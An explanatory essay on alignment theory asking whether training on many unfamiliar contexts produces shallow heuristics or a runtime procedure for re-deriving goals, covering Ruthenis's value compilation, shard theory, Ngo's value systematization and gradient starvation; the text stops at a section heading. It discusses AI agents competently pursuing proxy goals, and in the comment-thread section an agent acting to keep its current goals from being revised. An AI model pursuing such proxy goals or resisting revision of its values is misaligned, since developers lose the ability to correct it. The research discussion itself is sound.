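# Does Training Across Many Unfamiliar Contexts Produce Shallow Heuristics or a General Procedure for Re-deriving Behaviour?

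## What is the question, and where does it come from?

People use machine-learning systems in situations that their training did not contain. A system may have learned rules that work only in its training situations, or it may have learned how to work out suitable rules in new ones. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives their developers intend, because no developer can train a system on every situation it will meet, and a system that can rework its own rules might do so towards a goal that nobody chose. According to one proposal, a system trained in one kind of setting learns narrow rules, while a system that keeps meeting unfamiliar settings learns a general procedure for producing rules.

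Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, made the proposal in the comments on his own forum post, *Value Formation* (2022). Suppose we want a learner to become a utilitarian, someone who acts to make people happy, and we train it on the norms of a single society. Following those norms does make people happy there, so the learner adopts them and stops, because learning more would bring no further reward. In a society with different customs, it will still follow the old norms, which won't make people there any happier.

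Ruthenis then changes the training so that the learner passes through many societies, and the trainer often introduces one unlike any before it. Norms learned in earlier societies keep failing in new ones. Ruthenis supposes that to do well, the learner must acquire some way of bringing its behaviour back into line with people's happiness in a society it has never seen. He guesses that it would acquire "value compilation", which means inferring what a set of learned rules jointly achieves, adopting that as the goal, and deriving new rules from it. For example, the learner would work out that its first society's norms were for making people happy, start to care about happiness instead of the norms, and find out what makes people happy in each new society.

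He presented this as a hypothesis. His post is a theoretical sketch, which he calls a toy model, and it reports no experiments. Testing the hypothesis requires defining some terms first.

### What training leaves in a model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer supplies a score, either a reward to raise or a loss to lower. Gradient descent, the standard method, estimates which small change to each weight would improve the score on the current batch of data, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the step many times. If θ stands for the weights, J(θ) for the average reward and η for a small step size, each update is θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), with a minus sign instead if J is a loss. Ruthenis intends his argument to cover evolution and the brain's reward circuitry too. It requires only that the process be unintelligent and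 greedy, meaning that it makes whatever marginal change improves performance next and never makes performance worse now to reach a better design later.

The target objective, R, is whatever the training signal rewards (Ruthenis sometimes writes U). In the societies example, R is people's happiness. A proxy objective, such as obedience to local custom, agrees with R in most training situations but diverges from it elsewhere. One reason learners end up with proxies is that they may have no concept of R. Ruthenis gives the example of evolution, which selected stone-age people for spreading their genes. None of them knew what a gene was, so their drives had to attach to things they could recognise.

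Ruthenis assumes that a sufficiently capable agent has a world-model, an internal picture of the state of the world and its causal structure. It covers several levels of detail at once, including both atoms and spiders. A heuristic is a learned rule that recommends an action based on part of this picture. Formally, it is a function h: M → A, from a portion M of the world-model to a portion A of the available actions. "If an elder enters, stand up" is a heuristic. It is shallow in the sense used here because it links a recognised situation to an action without representing what the action is for. Training may have installed the rule because standing up pleases the elder, but the rule doesn't contain that reason. Shallow rules can still perform fairly well, and Ruthenis starts his model with an agent whose heuristics together secure, say, half of the possible reward.

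A context is a family of situations in which the same heuristics keep working, such as one society's norms or one type of maze. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model encounters no longer resembles its training data, and call the new data out-of-distribution (OOD). Moving a learner to another society is a severe distribution shift because the learner still applies its old heuristics, but they no longer work.

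Runtime is the period in which a model acts while its weights stay fixed. A language model answering a question, for example, can reason at length and react to what it reads, but this doesn't change its weights. According to Ruthenis, value compilation happens at runtime. Gradient descent builds the capacity for it, and the agent uses that capacity while acting. The line between training and runtime is less clear for people, because a person living abroad keeps forming habits. In a model with frozen weights, as Ruthenis points out, the initial set of heuristics is fixed, so any new rule has to be part of the model's running computation.

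### When a context counts as unfamiliar

"Training on out-of-distribution contexts" looks like a contradiction, since the data a model trains on is by definition in its training distribution. The phrase also caused confusion in the original discussion, where Ruthenis conceded that he had used "in-distribution" in two ways. He first used it to mean within one society, so that every other society was out of distribution, but later counted the move to a new society as part of the training.

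The contradiction goes away because a context is OOD relative to the training so far, and it stops being OOD once the model has trained on it. Suppose a learner trains repeatedly on the same ten societies, all present from the start. Training raises its average score across them, and after enough rounds none of them is new. A learner with enough capacity can then store ten sets of norms and a rule for recognising which society it is in, in which case it has learned only heuristics despite its varied training. If the trainer instead keeps adding new societies, each one is unfamiliar when the learner first encounters it, and the stored norms are of little use at that moment. Ruthenis's hypothesis is about this stream of new contexts, so a result obtained with a fixed mixture of contexts does not test it directly.

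In practice, the difference between the two is a matter of degree. A mixture so large that the model hardly ever meets the same context twice behaves much like a stream. A stream can also be less varied than it looks. For example, a program that generates endless mazes of one type supplies only one context, because the same heuristics solve them all.

Novelty alone may not be enough either. When the learner does badly in the eleventh society, gradient descent can install an eleventh set of norms. The learner's behaviour then improves because its weights have changed, without it re-deriving anything at runtime. Training favours a runtime procedure only if the score depends on how the learner performs before weight updates adapt it to the new society. That suggests visits should be short, societies should change often, and each visit should provide enough evidence for a newcomer to work out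 what is needed. The societies example does not state these conditions, and training schemes differ considerably in whether they meet them.

The phrase also has a more familiar use in testing, where a researcher trains a model, freezes it, and measures how well it does in a context that never appeared in training. Training on a stream of unfamiliar contexts is one possible explanation for why a model does well on such a test.

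### The exchange and shard theory

Ruthenis published his post in November 2022, when several alignment researchers were debating how a trained agent acquires values. Shard theory was one prominent answer. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed it mainly from evidence about humans in *Shard Theory*, a series of forum essays begun that July. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Alex Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or the idea of telling a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a "friendship" shard, which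 influences decisions in the friend's favour whenever the friend is relevant and is otherwise inactive.

In this theory, a mind contains many shards, and its behaviour comes from something like bidding among them, with each active shard raising the chances of the plans that suit it. No single objective ranks above the rest. When Quintin Pope, the theory's other main developer, appeared on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan described the approach as a search for what AI training has in common with the learning a person does within a lifetime. *Shard Theory: An Overview* also applies the theory's predictions to both humans and artificial reinforcement learners.

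In a note to his post, Ruthenis calls shard theory "basically correct", and his heuristics closely resemble shards, but he disagrees about what happens next. He expects a capable agent to treat its scattered values as clues to some common purpose and to merge them, partly because this would help it cope with unfamiliar surroundings. He writes that a preference utilitarian, who wants people to get what they prefer, could make moral judgements even in an alien civilisation, whereas someone who had only absorbed the norms of a small human culture would be at a loss.

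In the comment thread, this contrast became a hypothesis about training. A commenter who posts as Dalcy questioned whether the agent would represent its heuristics' behaviours and goals explicitly in its world-model, which it must do before any merging can happen. Dalcy saw arguments on both sides about whether gradient descent would bring that about. The argument against was that heuristics which already use planning would approximate R very well in familiar contexts, so gradient starvation (the disappearance of training pressure to learn more once an easier solution gives low loss) might remove any incentive to represent them, and the heuristics would keep controlling the agent's behaviour. In that case, Dalcy wrote, the result is "basically the shard theory picture", and they were very uncertain which picture was more likely. Ruthenis agreed that starvation would set in after training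 on one society, but argued that a supply of unfamiliar societies would prevent it from setting in at the level of shallow heuristics.

Another commenter under the post rejected the contrast behind the societies example, objecting that most of people's caring does not work by internalising a system of norms. The commenter argued that people also have broad, frequently active shards, such as "go home" or "make people happy", and expected these to transfer robustly to new surroundings without any unifying goal above them. If that is right, ordinary training in one society may already produce some values that transfer to other societies, a possibility that the choice between narrow norms and value compilation leaves out.

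It is also unclear how much a human example can show. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, describes a process close to value compilation but warns against generalising from human morality. People have a strong urge to systematise their ethics but a weak one elsewhere, and they rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food. He thinks AI systems may systematise their values much less than humans do. His warning applies to the societies example because it concerns moral norms, where readers most expect a thoughtful person to ask what the rules are for. That expectation is weaker for cuisines, since somebody who has lived in ten countries may like ten kinds of breakfast and never look for the principle behind them. Ngo still sees shards and unified goals as compatible. In *ricraz's shortform*, a thread under his forum name, he describes a gradual spectrum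 from heuristic to agent, along which everyday moral shards such as concern for others' welfare can combine into a thoroughly utilitarian subagent.

### Three claims

Ruthenis's short argument and the hope a reader might attach to it together contain three claims that are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

The broadest claim is that varied training produces a general procedure, meaning internal machinery that creates new context-specific rules at runtime. We can call this machinery a heuristic generator, whatever goal it serves. If a frozen model performs well in a context it never trained on, that is evidence for a heuristic generator, provided that no stored heuristic happens to work there.

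A narrower claim is that the procedure is value compilation, but many other procedures would pass the same performance test. Imagine a learner that arrives in each new society, watches whom the locals praise, and copies those people. It would fit in everywhere without ever forming a view about what norms are for. Where local custom makes people miserable, this copier would keep to the custom, while a value compiler would abandon it. But a learner that had come to represent happiness directly during training would also abandon the custom, without having inferred its goal from any earlier heuristics. Telling these learners apart requires evidence about what happens inside the model, in addition to how well it scores.

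The remaining claim is that the procedure serves the intended objective. Suppose that in every training society the people who win approval are also the people who make others happy. A learner could examine its norms, reason soundly to the conclusion that they were for winning approval, and then derive effective norms for winning approval in each new society. Ruthenis does not claim that value compilation would find R. He expects the training pressure to end once the procedure reliably produces a good proxy, and he allows that this proxy might be far from utilitarianism. Training on more societies would correct the error only if some of them contained a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy scores clearly worse on R than pursuing R does.

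Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the next, and a single result can support one claim while counting against another. Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of the wrong objective in a new situation. For example, a courier who crosses an unfamiliar city efficiently but delivers the parcel to the wrong house has still shown skill at finding the way. If an AI agent fails like this, the failure is some evidence that it learned a general procedure, leaves open whether that procedure is value compilation, and is evidence against the procedure serving the intended objective.

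## How would value compilation work?

Anyone looking for value compilation inside an agent needs to know its steps and what each one requires. *Value Formation* sets out the steps in order, from an agent that has only heuristics to one that has merged them into a single goal or a short list of goals.

### An agent made of heuristics

Ruthenis describes the environment as a causal graph, in which each node is a feature of the world with a current value and arrows run from causes to effects. Some nodes are the agent's observations, some are its actions, and some determine the reward. On each turn, the agent reads the observation nodes, infers the values of other nodes in its world-model, and sets the action nodes. The other nodes change in response, and the agent receives its reward.

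At this stage heuristics choose every action. Ruthenis thinks each heuristic would at first have its own small stock of knowledge, so a circuit for spotting cats would share nothing with one for spotting mice. But a nearby cat changes the odds of finding a mouse, so pooling this knowledge improves prediction. Training would therefore gradually build a single world-model.

Heuristics can also conflict, as when one prompts the agent to go left and another prompts it to go right. Ruthenis proposes a shared channel to settle such conflicts. Each heuristic sends the channel a number, its activation strength, which measures how strongly it promotes its action in the current situation. Some function of these numbers determines what the agent does. Heuristics can use different scales, so one whose strength runs from 0 to 10 would always lose to one whose strength runs from 30 to 500. The channel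 also lets one heuristic trigger another, which avoids repeating the same calculation.

The world-model and the channel each have a consistent format, so a new component could learn to use them fairly easily. The heuristics have no such format. Nothing in training so far rewards labelling heuristics so that the rest of the agent can identify what they are for.

### Why training would not aim the search at R

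Ruthenis then supposes that the environment is too complex for fixed rules, and that training therefore builds general-purpose search. The search takes the world-model and a problem specification, which is a set of nodes with desired values, and returns the actions that should bring those nodes closest to those values. Given "food in hand", for example, it could plan a route to a market in a city the agent has never visited. The quality of its plans depends on the accuracy of the world-model.

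The search can't have R as its permanent problem if the agent has no concept of R, although this would be the obvious design. That design would make the agent a "wrapper-mind", the term on alignment forums for an agent whose one fixed goal directs all its planning. Ruthenis argues that training would not produce a wrapper-mind aimed at R even in an agent that has the concept.

His main reason is that heuristics contain knowledge that the world-model lacks. Suppose someone camping in a forest at night hears crunching sounds and feels alarmed before knowing why. The alarm is useful because such sounds have often come before an attack, but that connection is stored only in the camper's tendency to react, not in their explicit world-model. If the agent bypassed its heuristics and searched directly for ways to pursue R, it would plan without this knowledge and perform worse, so a greedy process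 would not make this change.

A series of small improvements also wouldn't lead to such a design. Connecting the search to R could take many weight updates, and Ruthenis expects the search to contribute nothing until the connection is complete. Gradient descent needs each step to improve performance, so the search must do something useful from the start.

The existing heuristics provide that, because they already do much better than chance on R. Training can let them use the search. A heuristic that used to check a few fixed hiding places can now use the search to work out where a predator might be. Ruthenis thinks people have several versions of this arrangement. Pain gives them a problem to think about, fear makes them flinch away from certain plans, and a sudden threat makes them stagger back whatever the plan was. An agent at this stage does what it did before, but better, and it still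 has as many purposes as heuristics.

### From behaviours to goals

The search would be even more useful if it could use the heuristics' knowledge when planning. Training could make the heuristics readable one at a time, over many updates, or it could improve the agent's general ability to work out what its heuristics do. Ruthenis thinks the general ability would plausibly come faster. He adds in a footnote that this depends on the training scheme, since long episodes give the agent more time to work this out at runtime.

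The agent would study its heuristics much as an outside observer would. It would record when each one activates, which others it suppresses, and what changes in the world afterwards. It could also use its world-model to imagine situations and see which heuristics respond. It would first recover a contextual behaviour, such as "if you hear crunching in the forest at night, be on guard". From that it can infer a contextual goal, which is the state of affairs the behaviour tends to bring about. In this example, the goal might be "don't let a predator take you by surprise". Formally, a contextual goal pairs a node in the world-model with a target value for that node.

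The goal is more useful than the behaviour because the search can find plans to achieve it. Someone who has the goal can look out for strange smells or movement in the grass, rather than only waiting for crunching sounds as the behaviour dictates.

The agent would usually recover goals that differ from R, as in Ruthenis's example of a heuristic for playing chess. Training installed the heuristic because winning brought reward, but the heuristic refers only to the board. It also affects the game more reliably than it affects reward, which depends on many other things. An agent that asks what the heuristic consistently controls will therefore conclude that it is for winning at chess. In this model, the behaviours together approximate the goals, which together approximate R. Acting on the goals directly removes one layer of approximation, so training should favour it. This argument does not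 settle how close the final goal would be to R.

Ruthenis ends up treating every heuristic an agent has learned as a candidate value. An agent with many heuristics for chess, for example, should take seriously the idea that it exists to win at chess. A heuristic for folding blankets looks like a mere skill, but it is also a candidate value, though too weak to have much influence on the result.

### Merging the goals

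The agent now has a long list of goals, and Ruthenis gives several reasons why it would not keep the list as it is. If different goals control the agent at different moments, it undoes its own work. Going through the list before each decision is also slow. The goals are a good guide to R only in combination, so training might directly build in a drive to combine them. A broad goal also still applies in places where the old rules don't. The search merges the goals at runtime.

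The basic operation is conjunction. Suppose one goal keeps node x near a target and another does the same for node y. The agent notices that x and y both influence a third node, z, which stays within a narrow range whenever the two goals succeed, and it hypothesises that both goals exist to keep z in that range. This repeats the earlier inference from behaviours to goals, one level up. If the agent accepts the hypothesis, it adopts the target for z and stops caring about x and y for their own sake.

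Ruthenis illustrates that last step with a deontologist, someone who follows moral rules such as the one against killing. She concludes that she dislikes murder because people die, and starts trying to minimise deaths. This allows her to kill a serial killer, which her old rule forbade. Ruthenis's other example is a man who grew up rich and loves expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that he values status, and would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

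Some goals have no common effect that the agent knows of, like a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma. Ruthenis calls this disjunction. The agent keeps both goals and may find a link later, as its world-model grows. If the goals compete, the agent must balance them, and it can do so by reusing the activation strengths and choosing the plan with the lowest expected total activation. Ruthenis says he failed to find a compact general account of how such conflicts resolve.

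A weaker goal may almost always conflict with a stronger one, as a desire to smoke conflicts with a desire for health. If the weaker goal comes straight from a heuristic, the agent may have to suppress it entirely. But if the agent compiled it from earlier goals, the agent can break it back down into them, which Ruthenis calls decompilation. For example, the desire to smoke might have combined a wish to relax under stress with a wish to feel cool. The agent can then look for another way to combine those wishes, such as carrying a fabulous fidget toy, as Ruthenis suggests.

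Repeating these operations leaves the agent with a much shorter list of more abstract goals. The list may shrink to a single goal, but under this model it does not have to.

### A worked example

Ruthenis explains much of this with diagrams of unnamed variables, and Alex Turner commented on one that he wished it were an actual situation. A small numerical example makes the prediction easier to check.

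Suppose an agent builds rectangular animal pens in yard corners where two walls meet. The walls form two sides of each pen, so the agent needs fencing only for the other two, whose lengths are x and y metres. Training has given it one heuristic that moves x towards 4 and another that moves y towards 6. The total length of fence, z = x + y, therefore stays at 10.

The agent then meets a yard with only one wall. A pen here needs fencing on three sides, two of length x and one of length y, so z = 2x + y. The old heuristics still produce a pen of 4 by 6, which now takes 2 × 4 + 6 = 14 metres of fence. Suppose the agent has compiled its two goals into "keep z at 10" and can see how the new yard differs. It looks for lengths that satisfy 2x + y = 10. If it keeps y at 6, it must change x to 2. (It could also keep x at 4 and cut y to 2, which meets the compiled goal equally well.) None of the heuristics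 it learned in training gives x = 2, so the agent has derived a new rule for the new context without any change to its weights.

A compiled goal can also differ in strength from the pair of heuristics it replaces. If each activation strength is the distance from the target, a 5 by 8 pen in a corner yard gives the two heuristics strengths of 1 and 2. The fence is 13 metres long, 3 more than its target, so the compiled goal has a strength of 3. This fits Ruthenis's remark that a compiled goal is about as strong as its parents combined. With a 5 by 5 pen, each heuristic has a strength of 1, but the two errors cancel out in the total length. The fence is exactly 10 metres long, so the compiled goal has a strength of 0.

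However, every pen built in training also had an area of xy = 24 square metres, so "keep the area at 24" explains the two heuristics as well as "keep the fence at 10" does. In the one-wall yard, an agent that had compiled the area goal would build a 4 by 6 pen with 14 metres of fence, and so would an agent that had compiled nothing. A tester who saw only that yard could not tell them apart. A corner yard in which an obstacle forces y to be 8 would separate all three agents. The agent running on heuristics would leave x at 4, the one with the fence goal would set x to 2, and the one with the area goal would set x to 3.

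More corner yards of the same kind would not help the agent choose. As long as x is 4 and y is 6, every quantity that depends only on x and y stays constant, and there are infinitely many such quantities. To tell them apart, the agent would need to find its heuristics compensating for each other, for example by letting x fall to 3 whenever y rises to 7, which keeps the fence at 10 metres while the area drops to 21 square metres. But heuristics that each respond to only one length never do this. The world-model rules out some of these quantities, because an agent with no concept of area cannot compile a goal about area.

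Ruthenis acknowledges that several final goals may be consistent with the same initial heuristics. This doesn't trouble him for humans, because he thinks any of those goals would fairly represent what the person wants. For an AI, he worries that only some of them would leave humanity alive.

### What else shapes the result

The order in which an agent compiles its goals can also change which values it ends up with, which Ruthenis calls path-dependence. Ruthenis imagines somebody with three tendencies of equal strength: they like looking at spiders, they like reading about spider biology, and they want to flee when a spider is near. They live where spiders are rare, so the urge to flee almost never activates, and they compile the other two tendencies into "I like spiders". Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover their fear. They might revise the value to "I like spiders, but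 only from a distance", or suppress the fear because it conflicts with a value they already hold. If all three tendencies had been equally active from the start, the person might have decided that spiders are neat but frightening.

He suspects it may be weaker in a model with frozen weights. When a person lives by a compiled value for a while, it becomes a habit and receives the reinforcement that would have gone to older habits, which may die out. In a frozen model, a compiled value is only a thought, so the model can discard a bad one and start again. If models did this reliably, we could in principle predict a model's final values from its weights and world-model, without knowing what it had read or in which order. The order of the training contexts could still matter, because training determines which heuristics the model has.

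Compiled goals also depend on the agent's world-model, which can be wrong. Ruthenis calls it an ontological crisis when something the agent cares about turns out not to be what it seemed. In mild cases, the thing still exists. A person who learns that humans consist of cells can still care about humans without caring how the cells are arranged. In severe cases, the thing turns out not to exist, as when a religious person stops believing in God. Ruthenis expects the agent to then decompile the value into the goals that led to it, such as a wish for a higher purpose or a sense of community, and compile them again in the corrected world-model.

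He does not think an unfamiliar society would cause this kind of crisis. Someone who moved to an alien civilisation would have to learn a new language and new signs of what others feel, but these would add to their picture of the world without breaking it. Once they understood that the aliens were people, they would start caring about them too. On this model, a new context of this sort would change the agent's rules and widen what its goal applies to, but leave the goal itself the same.

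That prediction holds only if nothing interferes with the process, and Ruthenis thinks some heuristics would. One might block any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. Another might stop the compiling partway and leave the remaining inconsistencies in place, which is how he explains deontologists. Such heuristics have an advantage over the others because they can prevent their own merging. The agent can also misjudge what a heuristic is for, or skip the work and adopt a ready-made answer from a religion or an ideology. The final goal might then have little to do with the heuristics the agent started from. Ruthenis says all this might make the outcome impossible to predict.

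### Turner's objections

Turner called the post thoughtful but doubted much of the structure it assumes.

Turner doubted that heuristics would be as opaque as Ruthenis supposes. He argued that a network that learns to predict its own future observations has to predict its own heuristics too. Otherwise it would plan to walk out of the grocery store and be surprised each time it stopped to stare at the donuts. Heuristics would probably also share parts, since an agent that reaches for juice and for milk needs only one way of grabbing a cup. Ruthenis agreed that heuristics would have inputs and outputs in a common format, but replied that an agent could predict a heuristic from the outside without being able to read its purpose off its structure. He saw no pressure towards making that purpose readable. Self-prediction weakens Ruthenis's model less than it first seems to, because it gives the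 agent a record of when its heuristics activate, which is what it needs to reverse-engineer them.

Turner also objected to describing the search as finding the best possible plan. If asked for ice cream within three hours, such a search might spend all the agent's money hiring friends to buy it from different places. Turner expects real planning to consist of useful habits, such as checking memory and comparing a handful of options. Ruthenis answered that the effort of thinking and the resources to use are part of the problem specification, so the search would put little effort into getting ice cream. He conceded that his formula was somewhat misleading and said it was not part of his original conception of the search. He also conceded that activation strengths need not grow with distance from a target, as long as heuristics favour some states of the world over others. Neither concession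 affects the merging operations.

The disagreement over control is harder to resolve. Turner did not see why heuristics should lose control to the search, when general shards might direct the search instead. Ruthenis replied that his view had changed since the post, and that he now thought a collection of shards would not want to merge, but greedy training would give any sufficiently advanced mind a drive to merge its shards. He argued that an agent pursuing R directly could work out the best set of shards for any environment it entered, so given some time it would score at least as well as an agent with any fixed set.

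Turner had already complained that the post relies on "selection-level reasoning in a way which feels sketchy", meaning that it infers what training will produce from what would score well. Ruthenis said that he had tried to think in terms of small local changes. That fairly describes his argument about the idle search, which concerns what the next weight update could improve. It describes the argument from R-maximisers less well, because even if a finished design would score well, some steps towards it might not improve the score, and a greedy process needs every step to do so.

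Another exchange in the comments is about whether an agent's existing goals would get in the way of merging them. While the search is serving one goal, it might predict that compilation will override that goal, and act to prevent it. Ruthenis thought this unlikely early on, because each use of the search solves one immediate problem, such as escaping from danger, without considering the agent's later values. Training might also install the drive to compile values before the agent knew how to resist it. But he granted that the drive varies in strength, and that some people refuse to make their values coherent at all.

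The model is too informal for anyone to settle these disputes by running it. *Value Formation* contains no implementation and leaves a more formal description of the algorithm to future work. It also leaves to future work a proof that "heuristics" is a meaningful way to describe what training produces, an assumption on which everything else in the model depends.

### Ngo's value systematization

Richard Ngo describes a similar process in *Value systematization*, with fewer assumptions about the agent's parts. He defines it as an agent "learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases" of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physicists coming to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and sums it up as "grokking values". In grokking, a neural network becomes much better at generalising when training continues long after its training loss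 has levelled off.

Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving one's existing values and goals. Utilitarianism is his clearest example of putting simplicity first, since it replaces many moral intuitions with one principle and overrides some of them. In the pen example, both candidate goals replace two targets with one, so simplicity alone gives the agent little reason to prefer either. Conservatism would favour the area goal once the agent had seen the one-wall yard, because that goal leaves the familiar 4 by 6 pen unchanged.

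He also allows that a model could acquire more general values in more than one way. It might reason explicitly about which new values would best cover its old ones, which resembles value compilation. Gradient descent might instead slowly replace many specific values in the weights with a few general ones. The model could then finish training with a broad goal and never compile anything at runtime, but still behave much like a value compiler in a new context.

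Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. Suppose a model has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward there, and if that value is simpler, it might replace the broader one. So even if varied training produced a general goal, later training in a narrow setting could undo it.

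Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. He agrees that the account is very speculative.

Ruthenis went further in the comments, calling Ngo's model basically identical to his own earlier one and saying that he had "since updated away from it". He asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead, merely because W explains the other three. A builder who cares about pens of 4 by 6 might use the length of the fence as a quick guide, but would still measure the pen, and would gain nothing by starting to care about metres of fence instead. For an agent to give up its original values, the drive to merge them would itself have to be a value, strong enough to outweigh whole groups of others. Ruthenis no longer saw why training would always install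 such a drive, or why agents would acquire it on their own. He added that we expect value compilation mainly because we see people do it, and that they do it when they deliberately do moral philosophy, which has little to do with how gradient descent works. He still found his original story plausible, but highly convoluted and no longer needed.

His replacement is value translation. An agent models the world at several levels of detail, and it can restate a value about one level in terms of a higher one. If u scores the low-level details and e is the state of a high-level node, the translated value is u′(e) = E[u | e], the average of u over the low-level details, weighted by how likely they are given e. Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob but is planning for a whole economy may work for general prosperity because it probably makes Alice and Bob better off. The broad aim remains a means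 to the narrow one. Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would never confuse the two, but people do, and so they drift towards the broader value.

Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep. He argued that when two moral rules conflict, a person has no procedure for deciding between them until a broader principle provides one. He finds it reasonable to expect a highly capable mind to notice and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Ruthenis pointed out that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then act on whichever rule matters more to them.

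The two accounts predict opposite behaviour when the broad aim and the original values require different actions. In the one-wall yard, an agent that has compiled "keep the fence at 10 metres" shrinks the pen, while an agent that has only translated its values builds the pen at 4 by 6 and uses 14 metres of fence, even if it had been planning in terms of fence for years.

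## Why might unfamiliar training contexts favour a general procedure?

Value compilation needs machinery that works out new rules at runtime, and training has to build that machinery. Ruthenis argues that unfamiliar contexts would make training build it, based on gradient starvation and the limits of an agent's memory.

### How a working rule uses up the training signal

Gradient starvation is easiest to see in a model that picks one answer from several. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is L = −ln p. The model computes p from a score for each answer, and the derivative of L with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, so gradient descent pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p. When the model is guessing between two answers, p = 0.5 and the push is 0.5. Once it has learned a rule that gives p = 0.99, the push falls to 0.01. Every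 weight's update shrinks with it, so weights that could have encoded a better reason for the same answer barely change.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features in the data slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). A feature here is a pattern in the data that a network can use. The strength of feature i is sᵢ, and zⱼ* is how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the trained network's response to j, or dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0. They proved that when the learning of two features interacts, the stronger one starves the weaker. The proof assumes two-class classification and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

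A slight change in the data can cause starvation. The team trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the team shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

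In another experiment, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and every image was red or green. The training images came from two sources. Colour agreed with the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test images. A network trained on both sources in the ordinary way reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test, much worse than guessing. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% maximum that errors in the labels allowed.

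This network trained in two contexts and still learned the shortcut, because colour predicted the label well in both. The training data contained the information needed to avoid the shortcut, since invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every source, reached 67.1% in the test. Ordinary training did not compare the sources in this way. If the two sources were equally large, colour predicted 85% of the training labels and shape could predict at most 75%, so starvation was not the only reason for the network to favour colour.

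Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network could learn to play chess from it or learn to follow the arrows, and either solution gives zero loss on the book. It typically learns to follow the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess. One remedy is to supply several books with different markings, which is roughly what Ruthenis does with his societies. But a single book contains enough information to learn chess, and the team's own remedy, spectral decoupling, needs only one. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², where ŷ is the list of the network's output scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This limits how confident the network becomes in the first rule it learns, so it can learn others too.

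With this penalty, a network trained on the coloured digits scored 68.4% in the test, although the team had used the test images to choose λ. The network had still learned the colour rule, since it got only 9.4% right on blank images that showed a misleading colour, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned the shapes. Varied contexts are therefore not the only way to counter starvation. However, the penalty helped the network learn a second visual feature, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would lead a network to learn a procedure for making new rules.

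The formula for the push also shows that an unfamiliar episode can contribute far more than a familiar one. Suppose a learner spends 99 of every 100 episodes in societies it knows, where p = 0.99, and one in a society where its old norms give the right act a probability of only 0.1. The familiar episodes together contribute 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 to the total push, and the unfamiliar one contributes 0.9, almost half the total.

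That calculation assumes that somebody tells the learner the correct answer. An agent that learns from reward has to try the right action before it can find out that it was right, so unfamiliar contexts restore its training signal only if it explores. Suppose there are two actions, only the right one earns a reward of 1, and the agent chooses it with probability p. The average reward is then p, and its gradient with respect to the right action's score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 both when p is 0.99 and when p is 0.01. An agent that is nearly certain of its old norms will therefore learn very slowly in a new society, even though it fails there almost every time. In the comments under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, another of Ruthenis's posts, a critic imagined taking a trained chess program and rewarding it only for sending its king out unprotected towards enemy pawns. The program never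 plays such moves, so it never discovers the reward.

### From too many contexts to a generator

Ruthenis wrote *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* when several people on the forums, including nostalgebraist (2022) in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, were arguing against the idea that advanced agents will be wrapper-minds, with one fixed goal. Ruthenis starts by conceding that heuristics are faster than explicit planning and often work as well. Ruthenis also grants that some tasks have a complete solution, so a calculator doesn't need goals, and that even in complex surroundings, an agent's heuristics may together be a strong proxy for R.

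But suppose the agent moves among many very different environments, including some unlike any it has seen. Ruthenis argues that whatever proxy its heuristics add up to, that proxy will diverge from R in at least one environment. He concludes that only an agent that represents R explicitly can do well in all of them.

When his critic pressed him, Ruthenis made a more specific argument about memory. An agent's memory is limited, so if its training environment is complex enough, it can't store heuristics for all of it. The agent will keep meeting situations for which it has no ready-made rule, including some it met long ago, whose rules have since been pushed out by newer ones. To score well in these situations, it has to derive new heuristics on the spot, so training has to build a heuristic generator as well as heuristics. He suggests that an environment that changes gradually during an episode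 would have a similar effect, because the agent would need some way to keep itself on course.

He illustrates this with *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. A trainer could move the race into space, replace the simple keyboard controls with those of a real ship, or have the agent win by designing the fastest boat or by coaching the best pilot. The agent has to succeed on the first try. A rule such as "steer left at the buoy" is no use in most of these versions, while an agent that can work out what winning requires could do well in all of them.

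Ruthenis says he is ambivalent about the form of the generator. It might be a wrapper with a fixed goal or emerge from many shards working together, though he expects something more convoluted than either. So even if the memory argument succeeds, it establishes only the broadest of the three claims.

### How many contexts fit in memory?

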